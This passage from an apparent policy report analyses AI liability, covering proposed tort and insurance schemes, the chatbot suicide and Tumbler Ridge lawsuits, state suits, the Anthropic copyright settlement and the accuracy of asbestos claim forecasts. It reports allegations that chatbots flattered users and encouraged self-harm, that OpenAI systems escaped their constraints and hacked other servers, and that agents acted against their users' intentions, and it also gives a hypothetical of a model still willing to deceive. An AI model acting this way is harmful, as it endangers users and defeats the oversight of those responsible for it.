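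The size of the award depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can check. If that estimate were 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Experts disagree about such probabilities by far more than a factor of ten. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same kind of estimate when they decide how strict to be, and that a jury would at least know how one system had failed. That is true, but a regulator can revise a rule as evidence improves, while a company may have to pay a mistaken award at once.

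More basically, smaller accidents may not come first. Suppose only one in ten equally dangerous systems would cause a harm that led to a successful lawsuit. A developer whose system created $2 billion of expected harm would then expect to pay $200 million. With payment eight years away and a 10% discount rate, that $200 million would be worth about $93 million today. A court could correct for the missing cases by multiplying each award by ten, but the judgment-proof problem would return because few developers could pay $20 billion. Weil concedes that his plan works poorly if developers expect few smaller accidents to serve as warnings.

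Developers could also learn to prevent the visible accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. A company might train its system never to deceive volunteers in a clinical trial but not fix whatever made it willing to deceive people elsewhere. Weil would therefore allow the extra damages only where the best precautions against the smaller harm would also make a catastrophe less likely. Courts would also have to decide whether they would, probably from conflicting expert testimony.

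He proposes compulsory insurance to address several of these problems. A developer would need more cover as its systems became more dangerous, and could not deploy a system without it unless investors put up enough money to cover the risk. This would bring the cost forward to the day of release, so rare warnings and slow courts would matter less. It would also restrain developers who underestimate the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that, without a check like this, the companies most willing to release a powerful model will be the ones that wrongly believe it is safe.

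Requiring insurance would not solve the problem of measuring risk. If insurers refused to cover a risk they could not estimate, the requirement would amount to a ban for all but the richest companies. Weil accepts that liability also cannot easily reach foreign developers and does not cover the harm a company does by releasing technology that pushes its rivals to be less careful.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protection from liability as a reward for meeting a high standard of care. Private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers that met the standard, and certified developers would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models. This could improve safety sooner than a lawsuit would, because the inspection comes before the harm. But a certified developer would have less reason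 to prevent misuse that the certifier had overlooked.

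## The lawsuits over AI harms so far

On October 22, 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. Her lawyers describe the case as the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company. A year later, they asked California's courts to coordinate eight ChatGPT cases. They called the litigation "a newly emerging mass tort" in their petition, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026).

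The table sets this young wave beside the eight famous ones, as of early December 2026.

| Lag | AI chatbots | Median of the eight past waves |
|---|---|---|
| Product launch to first suit | 2.1 years for Character.AI, 2.7 for ChatGPT | 29.5 years |
| First suit to first plaintiff's verdict | None after 2.1 years | 4.5 years |
| First suit to global settlement | None after 2.1 years | 16.5 years |
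| First suit to documented change in conduct | Same day | |

The first suits over AI harms were filed about as quickly as the first suits against the makers of Vioxx and the Dalkon Shield. Among the past waves, only the Dalkon Shield litigation had produced a verdict within two years, so the AI suits are not slow in having gone that long without one.

The table covers physical and psychological injuries from chatbots, so it omits two other cases. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in June 2023 after ChatGPT falsely accused him of embezzlement, and lost in May 2025. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. We can infer little about chatbot liability from that verdict, because nobody disputes that a car is a product.

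### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, spent months talking to several of them before he died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida, alleging that they had released a dangerously designed product to children without adequate safeguards.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expression. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the same division between a system's architecture and the expressiveness of individual messages. A similar argument got the social media cases past Section 230.

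Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output, because users have a right to receive speech. Conway let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the output was speech. She could have changed her mind after hearing evidence, and other judges do not have to follow her ruling.

George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) repeats a Politico writer's description of the ruling as AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". The comparison overstates the ruling's importance, because tobacco plaintiffs got past many motions to dismiss during the four decades in which they received no payment.

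No higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning, because the parties and families from Colorado, New York and Texas announced a settlement in principle in January 2026, without disclosing the terms. In late April, Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) still described Garcia's case as in settlement talks. Her trial had been scheduled for November 2026 and could have produced the wave's first verdict.

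### Raine and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), calls the case the first wrongful-death suit against the company. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that they sued in both strict liability and negligence, so a ruling that ChatGPT is not a product would not end their case.

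The Raines had their son's chat logs from the start. They also alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If they can prove that, they will have evidence of what the company could have known about an individual user, which the Bendectin families never had.

The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had represented Garcia, filed seven more suits in November 2025, involving six adults and a teenager. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven had died by suicide. The survivors blamed ChatGPT for delusions and other psychological harm.

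The lawyers asked for coordination about a week later. The firms on their petition included the Lanier Law Firm, whose founder, Mark Lanier, won the first Vioxx verdict in 2005. The AI plaintiffs started with lawyers who had already taken a mass tort to trial, unlike the insulators who sued over asbestos in the 1960s.

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined twelve cases into a coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431. OpenAI had supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son, had opposed it. Murphy paused every case, including disputes over whether the complaints were legally adequate, until a trial judge took over. Coordination spares OpenAI from litigating the same questions in several counties, but a family that filed early may have to wait for later cases to reach the same stage.

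The coordinated cases, in which Microsoft is also a defendant, went to Judge Ethan Schulman. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that plaintiffs' lawyers told him at a July hearing that the number of cases could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. In August, Schulman approved four co-lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

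By December 1 there were 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The count had risen by 21 in ten months, or about two a month, while the earplug docket grew by thousands a month at its height. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the February order as the point at which AI injury claims became large-scale products litigation. The order created procedures for handling a large wave of claims, but there are still few claims so far.

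A related case is proceeding separately in federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and his family blames ChatGPT for feeding his delusions. His estate filed the federal suit, and hers sued in state court. OpenAI called this improper forum shopping, but in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal case, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) adds that he also refused to pause it, because the state case would not resolve every claim. He did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault, but his ruling means the two courts could reach different conclusions about the same deaths.

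### Product, speech and Section 230

OpenAI argues in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service, so strict product liability does not apply. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, finds some support for this in earlier cases, where courts typically treated software as a service. The families answer that OpenAI chose the features that harmed them. Their petition lists a memory that stores intimate details, mannerisms that imitate human empathy, and a tendency to agree with whatever the user feels.

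The families could lose this argument and still win on negligence, as K.G.M. did against Meta and Google. Strict liability would be easier to prove, though, because they would not have to show that OpenAI was careless.

Section 230 looks like a weaker defence for a chatbot than for a social network, because the statute counts anyone who helps create information as a provider of it, and ChatGPT composes its own replies. OpenAI still raised Section 230 in its answer to the Raines, but Character.AI did not rely on it when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case. A developer can argue that a reply merely rearranges what other people wrote, in the training data or the user's own messages. That argument is more plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page than when it tells a teenager not to speak to his mother.

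The speech defence is harder to predict. In an NPR story on Michigan Public's site, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argues that the real issue in these suits is free speech. He rejects treating chatbots as defective products and worries that strict rules would make them less useful to the people who need them. A book that discussed suicide sympathetically would have strong constitutional protection, and Goldman's supporters can argue that the same words should keep that protection when a reader requests them from a chatbot.

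The families reply that they are challenging the product's design, as the social media plaintiffs did. But design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot, because its excessive agreement exists only in the words it produces, while infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts contain. Claims about missing safeguards should be safer than claims about tone, since an age check or a rule that ends dangerous conversations is easier to describe without judging anyone's ideas.

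### Causation in the suicide cases

In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had violated its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. A jury could accept all of this and still find that the chatbot contributed to his death, because California's test for causation requires only that a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. But his earlier suicidal thoughts would give jurors another explanation for his death, just as Merck could point to a plaintiff's weight or smoking.

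The case of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died in April 2026, seems designed to avoid this problem. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, stresses that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*). The suit alleges that the chatbot introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted and that, when he asked whether he should kill himself, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

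OpenAI can respond that a teenager's private distress often leaves no medical record. In October 2025, the company published figures suggesting that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. Plaintiffs can cite the figure as proof that OpenAI knew the danger was common, while OpenAI can use it to argue that very large numbers of people are already in crisis when they turn to the chatbot, most of whom do not die.

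Courts often treat suicide as the person's own independent act, so the October suits also accuse OpenAI of deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide, which is a crime in California. A company that encouraged a death can hardly argue that the death was an unrelated decision. But the accusation is difficult to prove, because a jury would have to find that OpenAI's staff intended to aid and encourage suicide, even though they did not write the messages and probably never saw them.

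Some claims avoid these questions. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a man who says that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. Doctors can testify about what earlier treatment would have done, as they do in malpractice cases. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued in October, say they are recovering from psychosis caused by ChatGPT. Claims like theirs could far outnumber claims over deaths, but they would be harder to verify.

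### Tumbler Ridge and crimes by users

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Six of her victims died at a school. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June for "gun violence activity and planning". The company closed the account but did not tell the police, and she opened a second one.

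Seven suits reached the federal court in San Francisco in April. In September, 30 more people who had been at the school sued, including students, teachers and a principal (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37. Adding the 33 coordinated cases in state court makes 70, more than half of which come from one attack. The litigation so far is therefore closer to McGovern's air crash, with its fixed passenger list, than to asbestos.

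The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended alerting the police and that the department that handles public relations overruled it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the executive the plaintiffs blame had no part in the original decision and that public relations played no role. Internal messages should show who is right if the case reaches discovery.

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits, saying the company had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then filed its own suit in California. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

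OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge cases heard in Canada. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reported in September that the company argues the cases involve British Columbia's police, schools, gun rules and mental-health care, and that the witnesses are there. Those are ordinary grounds for moving a case. The move would also make the claims much cheaper, because Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000 in 1978, and inflation has since raised the cap to more than C$450,000.

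The chat logs are becoming public. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal them in full, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). She allowed narrow redactions for weapon-making instructions and third parties' names, and left the complete logs for a later ruling. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the federal law on stored electronic communications covered ChatGPT. The Tumbler Ridge families are getting this evidence within a year of the shooting, while DuPont's neighbours waited decades for comparable evidence.

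On December 7, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police. A company usually has no legal duty to protect strangers from a criminal. California made an exception in 1976 for psychotherapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person, but OpenAI says it is not in a therapist's position. It also says ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

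The plaintiffs can best answer by pointing out that OpenAI, unlike the game makers in the Paducah case, had flagged this user, and that its staff had debated calling the police. That makes an attack easier to foresee, but it does not by itself create a duty to report it. If a court imposed a duty only on companies that monitor their users, some might monitor less.

OpenAI also says that the shooter disliked its newer, more cautious models, wrote that she would use another company's, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. If so, it will be harder to prove that ChatGPT caused the attack. It would also show how safeguards can lose a company customers, since a user who is refused can go elsewhere.

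OpenAI makes a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That claim is easier to believe if nobody flagged the account in advance, so the two shootings could lead to different results under the same rule.

### Suits by the states

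Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, fifteen months after Garcia did. In the tobacco wave, 40 years passed between the first smoker's suit and the first state's. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal. The state is also conducting a criminal investigation over the university shooting.

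Florida went further on September 28, when it asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models, according to Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. The attorney general cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and hacked into other organisations' servers, according to Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as still under deliberation.

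On October 14, seven weeks after Meta settled with the states, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They filed separately in their own state courts, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that they share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when it knew they were not, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. Both claims closely follow the case against Meta.

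As in other attorney general actions, the states can avoid much of the argument over causation, so they cite suicides, violence and bad medical advice mainly as examples of danger. Arizona allows penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation, so 100,000 such violations could in theory cost $1 billion, though a court would first have to decide what counts as one violation.

The October suits also cover autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The states allege such agents have committed computer crimes and acted against their users' intentions. They cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tests its agents.

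Iowa's count could matter well beyond that state. Injury suits usually begin after a customer has used a finished product, but a dangerous test can harm strangers before the company sells anything. If the court accepts the claim, liability would extend to testing before release, when some of the largest risks may arise. But the claim fits awkwardly under consumer law, because the victims of an escaped agent may never have seen OpenAI's advertising.

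Private groups are trying to reach the same stage. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that a coalition of online safety and consumer organisations sued five leading AI companies in November to halt further development. They face a harder task than a state does. Courts seldom stop a lawful business over a disaster that has not happened, and private plaintiffs generally have to show an injury of their own.

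### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

The largest AI settlement so far was over copyright, not physical injury. In August 2024, three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, over its use of their books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. He certified a class of authors and publishers in July, and in August Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

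The whole process took one year. In the eight famous waves, the fastest global settlement took five.

Copyright law explains most of the difference. A successful plaintiff can choose statutory damages, which are sums set by Congress, without proving any financial loss. The range is $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 480,000 books, Anthropic's exposure ran from:

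480,000 × $750 = $360 million

to:

480,000 × $150,000 = $72 billion

The upper figure was about 40% of Anthropic's $183 billion valuation that September. A class had been certified and a trial was due in December, so a single jury could have imposed it. Anthropic did not need bellwether trials to learn what a claim was worth. It could also count the books, so new claimants could not keep arriving after the settlement.

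Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that similar claims against OpenAI over pirated books were going ahead. On October 13, 2026, a mother filed a proposed class action against OpenAI over children's data. That case could also move quickly if it rests on a law with fixed damages and a judge certifies the class.

Chatbot injury suits don't carry fixed damages and are unlikely to be certified as class actions. State penalties are the closest equivalent to a class action with fixed damages, because they also multiply a fixed sum by a large number of violations without requiring proof of what each person lost.

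### Safety changes since the first suit

OpenAI and Character.AI have both changed their products since 2024. The table lists the main dated changes and the events shortly before them.

| Date | Company | Change | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Character.AI | Announced suicide-hotline prompts, reminders after an hour's use and new limits for minors | Garcia's suit, the same day |
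| December 12, 2024 | Character.AI | Announced a separate model for teenagers | Suit by two Texas families, December 9 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Withdrew an update that made ChatGPT too flattering | Complaints from users |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls | Raine suit, August 26; federal inquiry, September 11; Senate hearing, September 16 |
| November 25, 2025 | Character.AI | End of open-ended chat for under-18s | More suits, September; California chatbot law, October 13; Senate bill, October 28 |
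| January 20, 2026 | OpenAI | Age prediction | Seven suits, November 6; California law in force, January 1 |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI | Removed the GPT-4o model from ChatGPT | Coordination of twelve suits, February 3 |
| April 28, 2026 | OpenAI | Published its policy on reporting threats | Tumbler Ridge shooting, February 10; public apology by OpenAI's chief executive, the week before |

The parental controls are the change most likely to have been caused by a lawsuit. OpenAI said on the day the Raines sued that it would soon introduce them, and a week later it promised them within a month. The federal inquiry and the Senate hearing came afterwards, so neither can have prompted the decision. But The New York Times reported Adam Raine's death on the day of the suit, and OpenAI may have been responding more to the story than to the prospect of damages.

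It is harder to tell what led Character.AI to ban open-ended chat for minors. The ban went beyond California's new law, which requires safeguards but does not forbid such conversations. When the company announced the ban in October, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. But much of the news coverage was about the lawsuits, and Garcia and Adam Raine's father had both testified in the Senate. The suits probably led regulators to ask more questions than they otherwise would have.

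OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, before any family had sued it over a death, so user complaints can be enough to make a company change a model. Pressure from users also led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying customers after dropping it in August 2025. The suits over that model may have helped persuade the company to retire it for good the following February, but OpenAI already wanted to move people to newer models, and few still used it.

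Nobody has shown how many injuries these changes prevented. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, by its own measure, an update had cut unsuitable replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Researchers would need data on what happened to users afterwards to tell whether fewer came to harm.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, nine months after it agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and the other families. Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion. According to the company's announcement, a buyer won its platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

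Bankruptcy normally pauses injury suits against the company and puts the plaintiffs among its unsecured creditors, who are paid only after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. A family still waiting to collect a settlement would generally be an unsecured creditor too. If each claim were worth the $6 million that K.G.M. won from Meta and Google, the whole purchase price would cover about five claims. A buyer can usually buy the assets without taking on the company's debts, so the service can continue while the claims stay with what is left of the company.

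Character.AI illustrates the judgment-proof problem, in which a defendant lacks the assets to pay damages. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hired back its founders. Much of that money went to shareholders, so creditors could no longer reach it. Google can pay and is also a defendant in several of the families' suits, but families with claims against Character.AI alone are in a much worse position.

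Character.AI's assets included its users' conversations, and TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to selling them. The company says user data will move to the buyer, except the accounts and data of people under 18. The minors' chats are private, but they are also the main evidence for families who have not yet sued, and those families could lose their cases if nobody preserves the records.

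### Insurance and warnings to investors

Insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the American insurance industry, made new standard wording available. One form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. A narrower form removes cover only for advertising injury, which includes defamation. Each insurer decides whether to use them.

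W.R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet.

These changes affect businesses that use AI at least as much as they affect developers. A clinic that loses insurance cover for its chatbot may demand that the developer pay for any claim, which would give the developer a reason to reduce the risk. The clinic may instead stop using the chatbot, which could repeat what happened with medical implants, when suppliers withdrew from a useful market.

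Large developers already have to bear most of their own risk. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. It reported too that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money for claims. Even $300 million would have covered only a fifth of the authors' settlement.

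Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. American securities law requires a company to describe its main risks and important lawsuits before such a sale, and shareholders can sue if it leaves out something important. A few weeks earlier, according to Axios, Anthropic had warned that a Federal Trade Commission investigation into possible consumer-protection violations could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Companies have good reason to list every risk they can think of, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic expects to pay a large sum.

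## How reliable forecasts from past waves have been

Asbestos offers the best test of mass-tort forecasting. Experts repeatedly predicted how many people would bring claims against Johns-Manville, and the trust that took over its asbestos debts has counted the claims since 1988. The forecast in the 1986 bankruptcy plan was too low by a factor of at least ten, while one from 2001 now looks nearly twice as high as it should have been.

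### The Manville trust's first forecast

In 1983, shortly after Manville filed for bankruptcy, the epidemiologist Alexander Walker published a forecast that grew out of work for the company. His central estimate was 45,000 claims between 1982 and 2009, with a "very indefinite upper bound" of 120,000, according to Senate testimony by the Manville trust's chief financial officer (Lederer 2005, *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*). In 1986 Manville told its creditors to expect 83,000 to 100,000 claims over the trust's life, until 2049. Under that forecast, the trust could pay every claimant in full.

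The trust opened in November 1988 and received more than 100,000 claims within a year. Some were a backlog, since the bankruptcy had blocked claims for six years. But by March 1990 the count had passed 150,000, according to *Findley v. Blinken* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court, S.D. New York, 1990). The average settlement, $42,000, was also far higher than predicted. A special master who examined the trust's finances called it "deeply insolvent".

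A judge halted nearly all payments that year. When the trust resumed payments in 1995, it paid claimants 10 cents per dollar of their claim's official value, and in 2001 it cut this to 5 cents. At that rate, it paid $10,000 on a mesothelioma claim valued at $200,000.

Austern (2002), the trust's general counsel, gave the Senate yearly claim counts. By the end of 2001 the trust had received 538,699 claims, more than five times the plan's maximum, with 48 years left. Its consultants expected another 750,000 to 2.7 million claims, which would bring the total to between 13 and 32 times the maximum.

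Austern traced much of the error to what he called a medical model. The forecasters had estimated how many exposed workers would fall ill and assumed that each would see a doctor before a lawyer. Mass screening reversed that order because lawyers paid for X-rays of people who felt well.

Walker had warned that the total would pass 600,000 if large numbers of people with only slight changes on their X-rays filed claims. By 2005 the trust had received about 573,000 claims from people without cancer. Walker had therefore estimated the effect of mass screening quite accurately, but he left it out of his main estimate. Lederer concluded that forecasters should give extreme outcomes more weight.

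### How the error reversed

The trust commissioned seven more forecasts between 1993 and 2005. Austern restated five of them for the same period, 2002 to 2049, which makes them easy to compare.

| Year of forecast | Claims forecast for 2002–2049 | When filings passed the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 48,600 | 2003 |
| 1995 | 266,000 | 2012 |
| 1997 | 333,500 | About 2015 |
| 2000 | 441,000 | By 2026 |
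| 2001 | 1,422,000 | Not reached |

The dates in the last column are estimates from two later counts. Hartley (2014), in *Manville Trust Issues Largely Useless Annual Report for 2013*, quotes the trust's figure of 843,300 claims by the end of 2013. By 2026 the trust had paid more than one million claimants, according to *Johns Manville & Asbestos*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm Motley Rice.

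The forecast more than tripled between 2000 and 2001 because claims had surged and the consultants based the new forecast on that surge. The figure of 1,422,000 was the weighted average of their eight scenarios. Lederer noted that the consultants themselves gave the scenario closest to that average only about a 17% chance of being right.

Austern also expected heavy filings because people who claimed in 2000 had first worked with asbestos between about 1958 and 1961, and American use did not peak until 1972 and 1973. He expected very substantial filings for the next twelve years and substantial ones for at least twenty-six. His reasoning was sound for predicting illness, but most of the claims did not depend on anyone being ill.

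In 2002 Weinstein and Lifland approved stricter rules for the trust, requiring better medical evidence and reducing the value of most non-cancer claims. Lawyers rushed to file under the old rules before an October 2003 deadline, and the trust received more than 100,000 claims that year. Non-cancer claims then fell from a peak of 85,000 to about 10,000 a year in 2004 and 2005 (Bates and Mullin, 2006, *Having Your Tort And Eating It Too?*). In March 2004, when the fall had already begun, an actuary who advised insurers told Claims Journal (2004) that she saw no sign of a slowdown.

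The trust settled 13,572 claims in 2024. If about 14,000 a year arrive until 2049, the total for the period in the table will be roughly 800,000. That is well above the 2000 forecast and a little over half the 2001 forecast. In 2005 a new consultant predicted about 900,000 more claims by 2054, with a range of 600,000 to 1.5 million. At the recent pace, the total would fall towards the bottom of that range.

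Even the collapse in claims was partly temporary. Hartley's *Manville Asbestos Trust Continues to Receive and Pay Material Amounts to Non-Malignant* (2011) reported from the trust's accounts that it received 20,800 claims in the first half of 2011, up from 8,900 a year earlier. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Current Issues in Asbestos Litigation* (2006) had warned of something like this, because many other bankrupt companies were about to open trusts and a lawyer could collect a small payment from each one for the same client.

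### National forecasts and who paid for them

National forecasts went wrong in similar ways. In 1982 respected analysts expected future asbestos costs to reach $38 billion. By the end of 2000 companies and insurers had already spent $54 billion, according to *Asbestos Litigation Costs and Compensation*, an interim RAND report by Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2002). The report described a history of failures to estimate the litigation's size "with any accuracy", then gave the latest projections. EHS Today's *Cost of Asbestos Claims Now Tops $54 Billion* summarised them as 500,000 to 2.4 million further claims.

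Nobody keeps a national register of asbestos claims, so the total has to be estimated from claims filed with the Manville trust. Up to 2002, about three-quarters of all claimants had filed with it. The trust has received at least 550,000 claims since the end of 2000, which suggests roughly 700,000 nationally if that share has held. That estimate is so far within the range that RAND reported, but the top of the range was almost five times the bottom, so it gave insurers little help in deciding how much to set aside.

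Cost forecasts were more accurate, partly by luck. An actuary at the consulting firm Milliman estimated in the early 2000s that American insurers would eventually pay $70 billion for asbestos claims. She told PropertyCasualty360 (2009) that she would probably raise this to $80–85 billion, and in 2012 the rating agency A.M. Best estimated $85 billion (Canadian Underwriter, *A.M. Best revises estimate for U.S. asbestos insurance losses to $85 billion*, 2012). Far fewer people were claiming than she had expected, but cancer claims had become more expensive, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

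The average payment per resolved asbestos claim has continued to rise. It grew by 191% between 2017 and 2024, according to company accounts analyzed in Stern and Wang (2025), *Snapshot of Recent Trends in Asbestos Litigation*. In a single quarter of 2025, 59 years after the first asbestos product suit, the insurer Travelers added $277 million to its asbestos reserves, according to Risk & Insurance's *P&C Insurers Face Mounting Asbestos Claims Despite Shrinking Reserves*.

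Most of these forecasters worked for someone with a stake in the answer:

- Manville produced the 1986 figure while asking creditors to approve its plan. A low number made the plan look affordable.
- The trust paid for the forecasts from 1993 to 2005. It needed to avoid running out of money, so it had reason to prefer caution.
- The consulting firm Tillinghast predicted a total cost of $200 billion. Biggs (2003), in *Quantification of the Economic Impact of S.1125*, told the Senate that her practice there served insurers and companies facing asbestos suits. Many of them wanted Congress to replace the suits with a fund.
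- RAND used its own institute's money, some of which came from corporations and trade associations.
- Bates and Mullin ran a consulting firm with clients of its own. Their article suggested that the trusts might pay claimants twice for the same injury, an argument that helps companies still being sued.

These interests do not explain the errors very well, because the same trust paid for forecasts that were much too low in 1993 and much too high in 2001. Independent experts also predicted too few claims. In 1993 a panel chosen by the courts predicted 317,000 future claims and the trust's consultants predicted 302,000, but the trust had received more than either number by the end of 2001.

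### Forecasting illness and forecasting lawsuits

Forecasts were more accurate for cancer claims than for other claims. By 2005 the trust had received 77% more cancer claims than the 1993 forecast for the period, but 8% fewer than the 2001 forecast. Non-cancer claims were 163% above the first forecast and 22% below the second. Actuaries can estimate future cases of mesothelioma from how many people worked with asbestos, when they did so and how long the disease takes to appear, but they have no similar calculation for claims based on faint marks on an X-ray.

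Forecasters estimated the number of cancer claims, then used cancer's share of all claims to calculate the total. The 2005 forecast included about 107,000 future cancer claims from people exposed in the United States. The total would be about 713,000 if cancer made up 15% of all claims, and about 1.19 million if it made up 9%. Both percentages came from the consultants' own range. The actual share depended on later decisions by lawyers, judges and legislators.

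Small changes in a legal rule could greatly change the number of claimants. Biggs found that the draft bill for the proposed national fund had looser conditions for one type of lung cancer claim than the Manville trust did, and estimated that the difference would let in another 172,000 claimants who had never smoked.

The number of claims also depended on a few individuals. Five doctors had supplied more than 20% of the diagnoses in claims where the trust knew the doctor's name, according to a news report republished by the law firm Waters Kraus (2005). No epidemiologist could have predicted when a judge would question those doctors under oath. The consulting firm NERA credits the fall in claims mainly to state reforms and to Judge Jack's ruling on silica diagnoses. But she ruled in June 2005, more than a year after claims to the trust began to fall, so at most her ruling helped keep the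 numbers down.

Even good medical forecasts can underestimate how long claims will continue, as the standard curves for mesothelioma did, according to Milliman's *Forecasting asbestos liabilities* (2026). Diagnoses have begun to fall, but law firms have spent decades building the staff, advertising and expertise to bring these cases, and will keep bringing them while the work is profitable. The curves also did not anticipate new claims over talcum powder.

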